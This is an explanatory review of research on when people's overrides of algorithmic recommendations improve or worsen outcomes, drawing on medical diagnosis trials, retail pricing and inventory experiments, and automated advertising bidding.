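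The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced their error by about 4%. The radiologists did take the model's predictions into account, moving their estimates 18% closer to its own. The predictions improved their accuracy when the model was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the model was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

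Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to radiologists treating the model's estimate as independent of their own, although both come from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the model puts it at 30%. The model's lower estimate already takes the shadow into account, so it is probably a reason to lower the 60%. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence would instead raise the 60%, because 30% is three times the usual rate. In the experiment, radiologists who saw middling predictions like this tended to raise their estimates.

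The researchers calculated that this mistake would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the predictions increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, where the mistake should have done no harm, the predictions cut the error by 9.5 points. In the remaining half or so, where either result is consistent with the theory, the error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by how common they are, the three effects add up to almost zero.

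Radiologists also gave the model too little weight. In the equation that best fits their behaviour, the evidence from the model has a weight of 0.26 and their own judgement a weight of 0.88, where correct reasoning would give each a weight of 1. The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86%. The radiologists' knowledge could therefore have improved accuracy a little, but they lost this gain through the way they combined the two sources. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the model, and few to a radiologist who has seen the model's predictions. The model dates from 2019, and a stronger one could change how cases should be divided.

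### Counting good and bad overrides

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examine seven sets of medical decisions in which doctors diagnosed each case alone, saw a model's answer, and then made a final decision. They report how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred. Adding up their counts gives how many overrides corrected the model and how many replaced its right answer with a wrong one.

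| Task | Doctors alone | Model alone | Together | Overrides that corrected the model | Overrides that spoiled a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
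| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

The doctors and the model together beat the better of the two only in the last three tasks, which were also the only ones in which the doctors alone were more accurate than the model. This matches the split in the 2024 review. In the colorectal study, 74% of the overrides that affected accuracy were right, compared with 37% for bleeding risk.

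Judging by Campagner and colleagues' counts, the losses in the four failures came much more from doctors keeping their own wrong answers than from automation bias, the tendency to accept a model's wrong answers. In those four tasks, doctors whose first answer was right kept it 86% of the time when the model was wrong, but doctors whose first answer was wrong switched only 34% of the time when the model was right. In the colorectal study, doctors accepted the model's wrong answers more often, but they also accepted 77% of its corrections. Campagner and colleagues instead explain the four failures by a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages doctors from correcting it.

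Asking doctors to commit to an answer first may have made them reluctant to change it, but the studies weren't designed to test this. The spine study also used only 12 X-ray images, and in five of the seven tasks the researchers simulated the model, so its mistakes may not resemble a real system's.

### Clinicians and language models

The largest of the recent trials enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 ordinary clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The model, GPT-4o, read the officers' notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officers were free to ignore.

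Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the group with the model had an estimated five or so fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. Reviewers who read the notes found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the model. If those improvements were real, they were too small or too slow to show clearly in patients' health within two weeks.

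In the same trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which warned of critical concerns, and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The model's instructions were meant to keep its advice in line with Kenyan treatment guidelines, so clinicians who rejected the advice were probably also departing from those guidelines in some cases.

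The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' 1,000 responses to be unjustified, but that total includes 195 responses in which the clinician fully followed the advice. Of the 805 that departed from the advice, wholly or in part, the panel must have judged at least 521, or 65%, to be unjustified. That minimum assumes that all 195 compliant responses were unjustified too. If none of them were, the share rises to 89%. The share for outright refusals alone can't be calculated from these totals. The panel also wasn't in the consulting room and may have missed good reasons that a clinician hadn't written down.

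Trials with written cases show larger effects for beginners than for qualified doctors. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students were right in 77.5% of cases with a language model and 32.4% without one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the benefit to physicians reading radiology cases depended on the format of the advice. The model's standard output raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

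An earlier trial, from 2024, also allows a comparison with the model alone. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% with the model and 74% without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians who didn't have it, which also puts it far above those who did. The physicians decided what to ask GPT-4, so some of the shortfall may come from questions they never asked rather than good advice they rejected. In a separate trial of 92 physicians on patient management, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

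Pooling studies hasn't resolved these differences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way, and their combined estimate was compatible with anything from a large loss of accuracy to an enormous gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model didn't always outperform it.

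### Models that outperform physicians

Nori and colleagues (2025), a team with ties to Microsoft, tested one of the company's AI systems on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of them correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the cases were unusually hard and that the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues.

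These figures compare AI with physicians but not with the two combined, so they don't show whether physicians' overrides would make the system more or less accurate. The earlier experiments give some reason to expect overrides to reduce accuracy when the gap is this wide. But written cases leave out any private information a physician would pick up from a real patient, so they can't show whether overrides based on it would help.

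Doctors who rely on a model may also become worse at working without it, which would reduce the value of their overrides over time. The most discussed evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Margondai and colleagues review. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths they have. The number of growths found per procedure also didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

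## Overriding recommended prices and stock levels

Several retailers have run experiments to measure how overrides affect profit. The results differ on whether overrides raise profit on average, but are more consistent about which products and orders benefit.

### How managers change prices at Zalando

Zalando's category managers typically propose price changes once a week. They can only lower the algorithm's price, and they always set the same discount in every country. Suppose the algorithm discounts a coat by 10% in Germany and 30% in Italy, and a manager who thinks the coat is going out of fashion sets 40% everywhere. That may be right for Italy, but it gives German customers an extra 30 percentage points off even if demand hasn't fallen there.

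Huelden and colleagues interviewed managers and others at the company and learned that deeper discounts were often a response to a trend that had left too much stock. Some managers also distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it reached its prices.

### Blocking the least promising overrides

Zalando's first experiment tested only the least promising half of the overrides. The researchers ranked the overrides by comparing the forecast profit margin at each manager's price with the forecast margin at the algorithm's price. Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30%. Unit sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%.

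The 237% is relative to the profit that the same products would have made in the same period if the overrides had gone ahead, not to Zalando's total profit. Because those products might have made a loss, the researchers divide by the absolute value of that figure. If the products would have made €100, a 237% gain means they made €337. If they would have lost €100, it means they made €137. The paper doesn't give the amounts in euros, so the percentage doesn't show how much money Zalando gained.

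Profit can more than triple even when revenue falls by more than half. Suppose a jacket costs the company €58, including delivery and returns, and a manager prices it at €60. Selling 100 jackets brings in €6,000 in revenue and €200 in profit. At €78, the company sells only 35 jackets and revenue falls to €2,730, but it makes €20 on each one, so profit rises to €700. The percentage gain is large mainly because the company made only €2 per jacket at the manager's price.

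Uniform pricing probably explains part of the result. After the blocking began, the same product's price in the blocked group varied more between countries than it did in the other group. The forecast was also informative within this weak half of overrides, where blocking the more promising ones raised profit by 58% less than blocking the others.

### Blocking every override

The second experiment included promising overrides as well as weak ones. It lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. When overrides were blocked, prices rose by 14% on the products that managers had wanted to discount, while unit sales fell by 39% and revenue by 38%. Profit fell by an estimated 13%, but the plausible range runs from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the overrides helped on average, but a large profit gain from blocking them all is unlikely.

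The average covers both good and bad overrides. Huelden and colleagues used the same forecast to split them into two halves. Blocking the half predicted to be better cut profit by 32%, and the plausible range excludes zero. Blocking the other half raised profit by about 10%, which could be chance. Category managers therefore improved some of the algorithm's prices, and Zalando could have predicted fairly well which ones.

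The worse half of overrides in the second experiment was the same slice that the first experiment had tested, but the estimated gain from blocking it was 10% instead of 237%. Noise in the second experiment doesn't explain the difference, because the plausible range for its estimate stops at about 30%. The blocked discounts were shallower in the second experiment, and the two experiments differed in countries and dates. The products in the first experiment may also have been closer to breaking even, which would make the same gain a larger percentage. The 237% is therefore a poor guide to what another company would gain from blocking weak overrides, or even what Zalando would gain in another month.

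Huelden and colleagues believe that the best overrides worked by going beyond the fixed limits on the algorithm's discounts. A manager who knows that a style is finished has a good reason to discount it further. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

### What two weeks can miss

In the jacket example, blocking the override leaves the company €500 ahead after two weeks, but with 65 unsold jackets. If it eventually has to sell them for less than about €50.30 each, a loss of more than about €7.70 per jacket, the manager's discount was the better decision. A 15-day test can't show whether this happens, and clearing excess stock was one of the managers' main reasons for discounting.

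*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* defines long-term profit in Zalando's newer pricing system as the profit from sales during a promotion plus the value of the unsold stock. That value is the number of unsold units multiplied by the average profit per unit that the company expects to make on them over the next 26 weeks. This favors holding stock back when the expected future profit is high and discounting deeply now when it is low or negative.

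Leaving out unsold stock makes blocking overrides look better than it is. The better half of the overrides raised profit even without counting the benefit of clearing stock, which strengthens that finding and weakens the case against the worse half. But some customers who buy at a discount today would have paid more next month, and a short test counts all of their purchases as extra sales. That error makes overrides look better than they are, and the experiments don't show which error is larger.

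### Replacing manual prices during sales events

Zalando holds sales events on about 35% of days in the year. Managers used to prepare for them by running the older algorithm, which took hours, and then changing its discounts by hand to reach a target average discount. The newer system takes minutes. It forecasts demand for each day instead of each week and picks the discount that maximises long-term profit plus α times revenue. If α is 0.2, the system will give up as much as €0.20 of long-term profit for an extra €1 of revenue.

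Across the 23 comparisons that Zalando pooled, the newer system earned 6% more profit than the partly manual process, with a plausible range of 0.8% to 11%. There was no clear change in revenue or unit sales. Because the newer system saved so much work, Zalando had decided beforehand that it only had to perform as well as the partly manual process.

The company changed the forecasts and the goal at the same time as it reduced manual pricing, so the 6% doesn't measure what overrides had cost. Without overrides, the earlier algorithm might have done better or worse than the manual process. The comparisons were also too short to show much about leftover stock. People now make one decision about the company's priorities, the value of α, instead of thousands about individual products. They choose it after seeing how several values would affect profit, revenue and the average discount, and they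 can still step in during an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Which car parts to keep in stock

A longer experiment found a clearer loss from overrides at the US car parts retailer whose buyers rejected most suggestions to remove weak products. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The experiment's 12-month length matters because the business sells through its stock only about once a year.

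The buyers did much better with new products. Their overrides raised profit by more than 23% for parts in the growth stage, according to George Mason University. The software forecast demand from sources such as local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history, which new parts lack. Buyers, however, could ask suppliers which parts were failing. Manufacturers see this before independent retailers do, because owners usually have cars under warranty repaired at dealerships, which buy parts directly from the manufacturer. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers discussed these failures all the time.

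Most parts were mature or in decline, so losses on these outweighed the gains on new ones. Suppose new parts would bring in 5% of profit under the software alone. A 23% gain on them adds about 1.2% to total profit, so overrides on other parts must have cost about 7% of the total to produce the overall loss of 5.77%. On these figures, letting buyers override only on new parts would turn that loss into a gain of about 1%.

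FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* summarises a study of one product category at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode 48% of stocking recommendations. The researchers judged that about four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation they could have improved. Their judgement was more valuable for new parts and for parts with volatile demand.

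Some of the mistakes came from pressure by independent store owners rather than poor forecasting. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones, whose owners wanted to tie up less cash in stock and suspected that the model was a sales ploy. Managers overrode recommendations about equally often for both kinds of store, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced stock, compared with only 7% for company stores. The overrides made under this pressure led to worse stocking decisions.

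### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants raised profit by an average of 4.92% when they could change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. A merchant could raise the forecast for a part, but the algorithm still weighed that part against everything else and decided what to stock. In the earlier experiment, the buyer's veto replaced the software's decision. This difference may explain why one experiment found a gain and the other a loss, but nobody has tested the two arrangements side by side.

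Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”*, provide a rare measurement of the private information and noise in merchants' changes to an algorithm's forecasts. They calculate that the changes had a variance of 2,361, which would have been added to the variance of the forecast error if the changes had been unrelated to the algorithm's errors. But merchants tended to raise forecasts that were too low and lower those that were too high, which reduced the variance by 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,768. The forecasts would have got worse if the merchants' changes had offset the algorithm's errors less than half as closely as they did.

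New products again benefited most. Merchants cut the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth-stage parts, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established parts. Just 521 of the 17,476 parts were in their growth stage.

The profit gains were also concentrated in products that had earned the most the year before. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the total benefit, partly because it earned 62% of gross margin. But merchants also seem to have forecast these products better. Their changes reduced forecast error in the higher-earning half of products, while error rose slightly in the lower-earning half, though that increase could be due to chance. Overrides lost money in some of the lower-earning groups, which offset about a tenth of the gains elsewhere. Kesavan and colleagues interpret earnings as a measure of motivation because they think merchants take more care when more money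 is at stake.

### Salespeople and models of themselves

Salespeople at an American metals seller received price recommendations based on their own past decisions. The company cuts aluminium and steel to order, and its salespeople price each request. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a separate model of each salesperson, estimating how that person's profit margins had depended on recorded facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the customer's buying history. They didn't use data on which prices customers had accepted, so the model imitated the salesperson's pricing and wasn't designed to improve on it.

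The experiment covered 2,075 quotes over eight business days. Salespeople entered their own price for each quote and then received an email. For a random 60% or so of quotes, the email showed the price from their own model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The other emails contained only a request to confirm the price, so that salespeople reviewed their price in both groups. Average profit per item quoted was $105.11 with the recommendation and $94.16 without it, a gain of about 11%.

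A model that copies a salesperson's pricing can outperform the salesperson because it applies their usual rule consistently, unaffected by a bad morning or a memorable phone call. Profit rose because customers accepted more quotes, while the profit on accepted quotes didn't clearly change. The model suggested a higher price than the salesperson in 62% of cases, but the benefit seems to have come mainly from cases where it suggested a lower one.

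The 11% gain may be too high. Salespeople moved towards the model's price in only 19.5% of quotes. If these quotes produced the whole gain and were otherwise typical, profit on them rose by about $56 per item, or 60%. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also used a statistical estimate of customer responses to simulate letting the model set every price, and found a gain of only 4.9%. Salespeople may have followed the advice where it was most useful, but the 11% comes from eight days of trading, so luck could also have inflated it.

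In *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, an earlier account of the project, Karlinsky Shichor (2018) recalls speaking to salespeople, almost all of whom thought the model might help their colleagues but not them, because their own customers were different. They can't all have been right, but each had some information the model lacked. For example, a salesperson who hears on the phone that an order is urgent may know that the customer will pay more.

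The researchers therefore built a second model that uses details of the order and the customer to predict whether the salesperson or the pricing model would earn more, and assigns the quote accordingly. In the simulation, this hybrid earned 7.8% more than the salespeople and also beat full automation. It assigned complex orders, such as those with many items or metal that needed processing, to salespeople. According to Columbia Business School, orders from new customers also benefit from a salesperson, while common orders from repeat customers suit the model. The field experiment tested only advice, so the hybrid's advantage depends on real customers behaving like the simulated ones.

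### What managers pay attention to

Knowing more than the model doesn't help if managers use a poor rule to decide when to act. Before Zara introduced its system for clearance prices, managers usually marked a product down if it wasn't on course to sell out by the end of the sale. The system instead maximised revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. For example, selling 70 of 100 coats at €50 brings in €3,500, while selling all 100 at €30 brings in €3,000.

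The managers kept following their old rule. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that they were more likely to reject a recommendation, and departed further from it, when a product looked slow to sell out. The median recommendation each week was to make no further markdown, but the median markdown managers chose was about 20%. Their pay depended on revenue, so the incentive scheme doesn't explain this. The more likely explanation is that their screens prominently showed stock and the speed of sales, as the old weekly reports had.

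Zara then began showing managers a measure of revenue, which had no clear effect on adherence, perhaps because a score between 0 and 100 meant little by itself. A year later, the company put each manager's score from the previous year beside the current one. Adherence among franchises rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the stores, and by 15 points among the managers who had followed the system least. Zara didn't assign the changes at random, so something else may have affected franchises at the same time. Revenue also improved over the period, but the study can't show how much of that came from higher adherence. The best evidence that the recommendations were good is a pilot in 2008, which raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

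*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment that gave store managers at a pharmacy chain authority over prices. The managers tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive, and the stores lost sales and revenue. The effect was strongest among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition. Lower revenue doesn't necessarily mean lower profit, as Zalando's first experiment shows, but follow-up laboratory experiments suggest that the managers raised prices partly because they paid too little attention to demand. Participants raised prices more when they had to click to see how demand would respond. Making repeated decisions with immediate feedback reduced the problem.

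The pharmacy managers didn't start changing prices until two months into the experiment, so a two-week test would have shown no effect from giving them the authority to do so.

### Which overrides pay

Across these companies, overrides tend to help when the model has little relevant history and the reviewer has another source of information, as with new car parts and unusual metal orders. The finding for new parts is the most reliable, because it appears in two field experiments and in the study of everyday stocking decisions. But all three come from the same industry, where warranties give suppliers early information about demand. A fashion buyer with no equivalent source might do no better than the model on a new product, because the buyer would also have little relevant information.

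The evidence that supplier contacts make the difference is weaker. In the spare-parts experiment, merchants' changes raised profit more for products from large suppliers, which presumably know more about the market. But it isn't clear that the changes improved forecasts more for those products than for small suppliers' products. The merchants may have had useful information that the accuracy measure missed, or good decisions may be worth more on large suppliers' parts.

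A high price or a large profit margin isn't enough to justify an override. Spare-parts merchants did well on the products that earned the most, but pharmacy managers, who also focused on expensive products, did badly. The merchants adjusted forecasts and an algorithm still made the stocking decision, while inexperienced pharmacy managers set prices themselves.

Whether an override helps may also depend on its direction. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analyse about 147,000 forecasts from six studies of companies that let people adjust a system's predictions. The adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially when the reduction was large, while raising one was more likely to do harm. This may be because people make large reductions when they have specific bad news, such as a lost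 customer, but raise forecasts out of general optimism. Cutting stock can still be a mistake. At the car-parts retailer, managers who cut stock to please independent store owners often removed products that would probably have sold.

The cases in which an override helps also change as the model improves. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, from the Walton College of Business, reports a field study with about 575,000 observations in which planners made smaller corrections as a retailer's forecasting system became more accurate. A new car part builds up a sales history within a year or two, after which a buyer who was right to override the software at first may have little to add.

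## Valuing advertising with a model and a person

A category manager who dislikes a recommended price can change it before customers see it. Advertisers rarely get that chance online, because software chooses a bid for each ad while the web page is loading. People override this software mainly by changing the information and goals it uses, or by setting one bid for a large group of ads.

### How advertisers buy an ad

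An *impression* is one showing of an ad to one person. When someone opens a page with space for an ad, the site usually sells that impression in an auction. An exchange is a marketplace where many sites sell their ad space. Waisman, Nair and colleagues (2021) report in *Online Causal Inference for Advertising in Real-Time Bidding Auctions* that a single exchange holds billions of these auctions a day, each taking less than 100 milliseconds on average.

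Google, Meta and LinkedIn run the bidding for advertisers on their own sites. For ads elsewhere, advertisers typically use a buying firm called a demand-side platform, whose software bids for them.

Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, follows an ad through LinkedIn's system. An advertiser sets a budget of $1,000 and wants as many clicks as possible from machine-learning engineers. When one of them logs in, a model predicts the chance that they will click the ad. A bidding algorithm then chooses a bid, taking into account the remaining budget, the size of the audience and any cost limit the advertiser has set. LinkedIn ranks the competing ads by a score that combines the prediction with the bid.

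In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own.

*How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024) reports that more than 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding in 2023. It also cites the UK competition regulator, which found in 2020 that 90% to 100% of British advertisers on Facebook used Facebook's default automated bidding. That default didn't let them set a maximum bid, so they could override the system only through choices such as the budget and the goal.

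### What a click is worth

Suppose 2% of the people who click on a shop's ad go on to spend €40. A hundred clicks then bring in €80, or €0.80 per click. The shop keeps only €15 of each €40 after paying for the product and delivery, so its profit is €0.30 per click. If half of these buyers would have bought anyway, the ad causes only one of the two sales, and the shop can afford to pay at most €0.15 per click. This is the click's *incremental value*, the profit from sales that would not have happened without the ad.

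If the shop bids €0.80 and the runner-up bids €0.50, the shop wins and pays €0.50 per click. After 100 clicks, it has spent €50. The ads have produced one extra sale and €15 of margin, so the shop has lost €35. The campaign still looks profitable because the sales report shows €80 of revenue.

Waisman and colleagues show that the best bid in a second-price auction equals the ad's incremental value. If the shop bids €0.15, it wins whenever the runner-up bids less, and it pays less than the click is worth. A higher bid would add only clicks that cost more than €0.15, and a lower one would lose some that cost less. An advertiser whose budget runs out early should bid below the click's value to save money for cheaper clicks. The best bid for an impression is also its value, which is €0.0015 if 1% of the people who see the ad click on it.

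### Correcting the inputs or changing the bids

The shop can correct all its bids by changing the value of a sale in the system from €40 to €7.50, half of the €15 margin. The system then multiplies €7.50 by the predicted 2% chance of a sale and bids €0.15. It can still bid more for people who are more likely to buy.

People can also usefully correct a model for events that aren't yet in its data. If a coat sells out at noon, clicks on its ad become almost worthless, but a model trained on last week's sales may keep predicting a 2% chance of a sale until enough clicks have failed to produce one. A shop planning a one-day promotion for tomorrow knows that customers will be more likely to buy and that each sale will earn less. In both cases, the shop has information that isn't yet in the model's data and can easily check it.

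The case for changing individual bids is much weaker. Nobody can review an auction that lasts a tenth of a second, so a person has to set one bid for a whole group of clicks. Suppose half the clicks in a group are worth €0.25 and half €0.05, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid, which is always €0.10. A person who bids the average value, €0.15, wins both kinds, gaining €0.15 on each good click and losing €0.05 on each poor one. A system that can tell them apart buys only the good clicks and earns 50% more.

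This advantage depends on the system ranking people by how much the ad changes their behavior. If it ranks them by how likely they are to buy, it may bid most for people who would have bought anyway. Raising or lowering bids for a large group does little to correct this, but a person who suspects the problem can change what the system optimizes for.

The evidence from car parts also favours correcting inputs. Merchants raised profit when they adjusted demand forecasts, while buyers who vetoed the software's decisions lowered it. None of the advertising studies below compares correcting a bidding system's inputs with changing its bids.

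A person can also make the system worse by giving it a poor goal. A study for an American advertisers' association, summarised by the law firm Reed Smith, found that advertisers put low cost ahead of value. Suppose 1,000 impressions cost €1 on one site, where people see 20% of them, and €3 on another, where people see 75%. The first site costs €5 per thousand ads seen, and the second costs €4. An advertiser who overrides the system to lower the cost per impression would move money to the worse site.

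### Measuring incremental value

A shop can find its margin in its accounts, but not how many customers would have bought without the ad. The most reliable way to find out is to withhold the ad from some people at random and compare how much the two groups buy. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data* (2022) describes such experiments covering hundreds of thousands of products.

Such tests need many people because most ads change few purchases. If 1% of people buy without the ad and 1.1% buy with it, a shop needs about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small advertiser may never reach that many people.

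Borrowing someone else's estimate is risky because advertisers differ in the returns they can generate, as Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023) found in a large field experiment on Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*. Competitors' bids aren't a reliable guide either. In *Revealed Preference and Welfare Considerations in Online Advertising Markets*, Wilbur (2023) argues that most advertisers' spending doesn't reveal what ads are worth to them, partly because they struggle to estimate the ads' effect. The exceptions may include advertisers who buy their own ads, aim for measurable results and try to estimate incremental effects.

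Buying firms also charge for running these tests, and W. P. Carey News' *Control tweak* reports that the price can be too high for small advertisers. Waisman and colleagues propose a cheaper method that learns an ad's value while bidding. Their algorithm tries different bids, records whether people buy after it wins or loses, and increasingly chooses the bids that seem most profitable. It has to lose some auctions to learn how people behave without the ad. The researchers tested the method only in simulations, where it cost much less than conventional experiments.

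#### Switching off the buying firm's optimiser

Ad-buying firms' own software makes it harder to value ads because it includes a performance optimiser, which raises bids for people who seem likely to click or buy. These people see more ads and buy more, so an advertiser who compares them with people who saw fewer ads will probably overestimate the ads' effect.

*Bypassing Performance Optimizers of Real Time Bidding Systems in Display Ad Valuation* examines what happens when an advertiser switches the optimiser off. The bias can then reverse. The advertiser stops bidding more for promising people while its competitors still do, so it tends to lose the auctions for those people and win the ones for people nobody else wants. The people who see its ad most often are then poor prospects, so the ad looks less effective than it is.

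The researchers avoided this problem by limiting some people to three ads a day, others to six and others to nine. A person with a higher limit sees more ads for a reason unrelated to their interest in the product. Suppose people with a limit of three see two ads a day on average and 1% of them buy, while people with a limit of nine see four ads and 1.2% buy. The two extra ads raised the chance of a purchase by 0.2 percentage points, or 0.1 points each.

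Two large randomised experiments, covering the United States and Asia, and both computers and phones, found that additional ads increased the response. The method also cost much less than using the optimiser. But comparing limits of three and nine ads measures the value of extra ads, which may be very different from the value of the first. The estimate may also no longer apply once the advertiser switches the optimiser back on, because the optimiser will choose different people. The experiments offer a way to correct an input, but they don't show whether advertisers who bid without an optimiser make more profit.

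### Conflicts of interest in automated bidding

Zalando's recommended prices came from its own model, which was meant to increase the company's profit. But bidding software often belongs to a firm that earns money from the advertiser's spending, so a recommendation can benefit that firm and hurt the advertiser.

Suppose a shop pays a platform €5 for every purchase by someone who saw the shop's ad. Loyal customers have a 10% chance of buying without the ad and a 10.5% chance with it. New customers have a 1% chance without it and a 3% chance with it.

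| | Loyal customer | New customer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the ad | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of buying with the ad | 10.5% | 3% |
| Platform's expected fee | €0.525 | €0.15 |
| Shop's extra margin, at €15 a sale | €0.075 | €0.30 |
| Shop's gain or loss after the fee | −€0.45 | +€0.15 |

The platform earns more by showing the ad to loyal customers, although the shop loses money on them. Cutting the fee to €1 would reduce the shop's losses, but the platform would still earn three and a half times as much from a loyal customer as from a new one.

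Frick, Belo and Telang (2023), in *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*, tested for this problem in a randomised experiment with 208,538 consumers. The campaign used retargeting, which shows a shop's ads on other websites to people who have visited the shop's site. The researchers randomly assigned these people to the shop's ads or a charity's, so they could measure how much the shop's ads changed purchases. They could also see how the platform's bids varied from person to person.

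The platform targeted people who were more likely to buy, which its contract rewarded. This would have been good for the shop if the ads had also worked better on those people, but the researchers found no evidence that they did. They estimate that the platform's bidding reduced both the shop's profit and total welfare.

The experiment is strong evidence that the platform followed its incentives. It is weaker evidence about which people responded best to the ads, because detecting a difference in an ad's effect between two groups takes much more data than detecting the effect itself. Retargeting may also be an especially bad case, since people who have just visited a shop are often about to buy anyway.

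Frick and colleagues propose that the shop let the platform bid only for consumers who are likely to be profitable, using estimates of how likely each one is to buy without the ad and how much the ad would change that. The shop would then override the platform's choice of audience but leave the bidding to the platform. The shop would need an experiment to produce the estimates.

#### Spending the whole budget

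A conflict can arise even when the system does what the advertiser asked. Suppose clicks are worth €0.15 each to the advertiser, who asks for as many as possible from a daily budget of €1,000. With a low bid, the system could buy 4,000 clicks at an average of €0.10, and the advertiser would make a profit of €200. With a high bid, it could buy 5,000 at an average of €0.20, which would use up the budget and lose the advertiser €250. The system chooses the high bid because it gets more clicks, and the platform collects an extra €600.

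A bid chosen this way would rise if the advertiser doubled the budget, although the clicks would be worth no more than before. Limiting the average cost to €0.15 a click would prevent the loss but could also remove the profit, because the system could use the savings on cheap clicks to buy others for more than they are worth. The advertiser does better by having the system maximize profit instead of clicks, if the system allows it, or by capping what it pays for any single click.

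Buying firms can have similar conflicts. Sang Pil Han, who worked on the study of performance optimisers, gives the example of an advertiser who wants to reach a million different people through a firm that earns its fee from clicks or sales. If few of those people are likely to click, the firm has a reason to show the ads to others. The UK regulator also warned that platforms with market power may be able to use automated bidding to extract more money from advertisers, but this warning was not a finding that they have done so.

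### Advertisers who follow recommended bids

Some platforms recommend a bid and let the advertiser decide. Zhu and Song (2024), in *Design Information Disclosure under Bidder Heterogeneity in Online Advertising Auctions*, studied a Chinese platform similar to Yelp, where wedding businesses bid for places in search results. In August 2019, the platform began showing advertisers in Xi'an recommended bids for the top three places. Advertisers could accept a recommendation with one click on a button marked "Use This Price".

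The platform ranked ads by multiplying each advertiser's bid by a quality score. To recommend a bid for the top place, it divided the previous day's second-highest product by the advertiser's own quality score. If that product was 6 and the advertiser's score was 0.12, the recommended bid was 50 yuan. This is roughly the lowest bid that would have won the top place the day before. The calculation leaves out what a customer is worth to the advertiser, so the advertiser can't use it to judge whether the top place is worth having. Recommendations for that place averaged about 55 yuan, while advertisers' actual bids averaged about 23.

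Zhu and Song compared Xi'an with Chengdu, a similar city where advertisers saw no recommendations until October. After the change, bids rose 35% relative to Chengdu's, and the price per click rose 19%. The price rose less because it depends on the next advertiser's bid. The increases were largest for the top five places.

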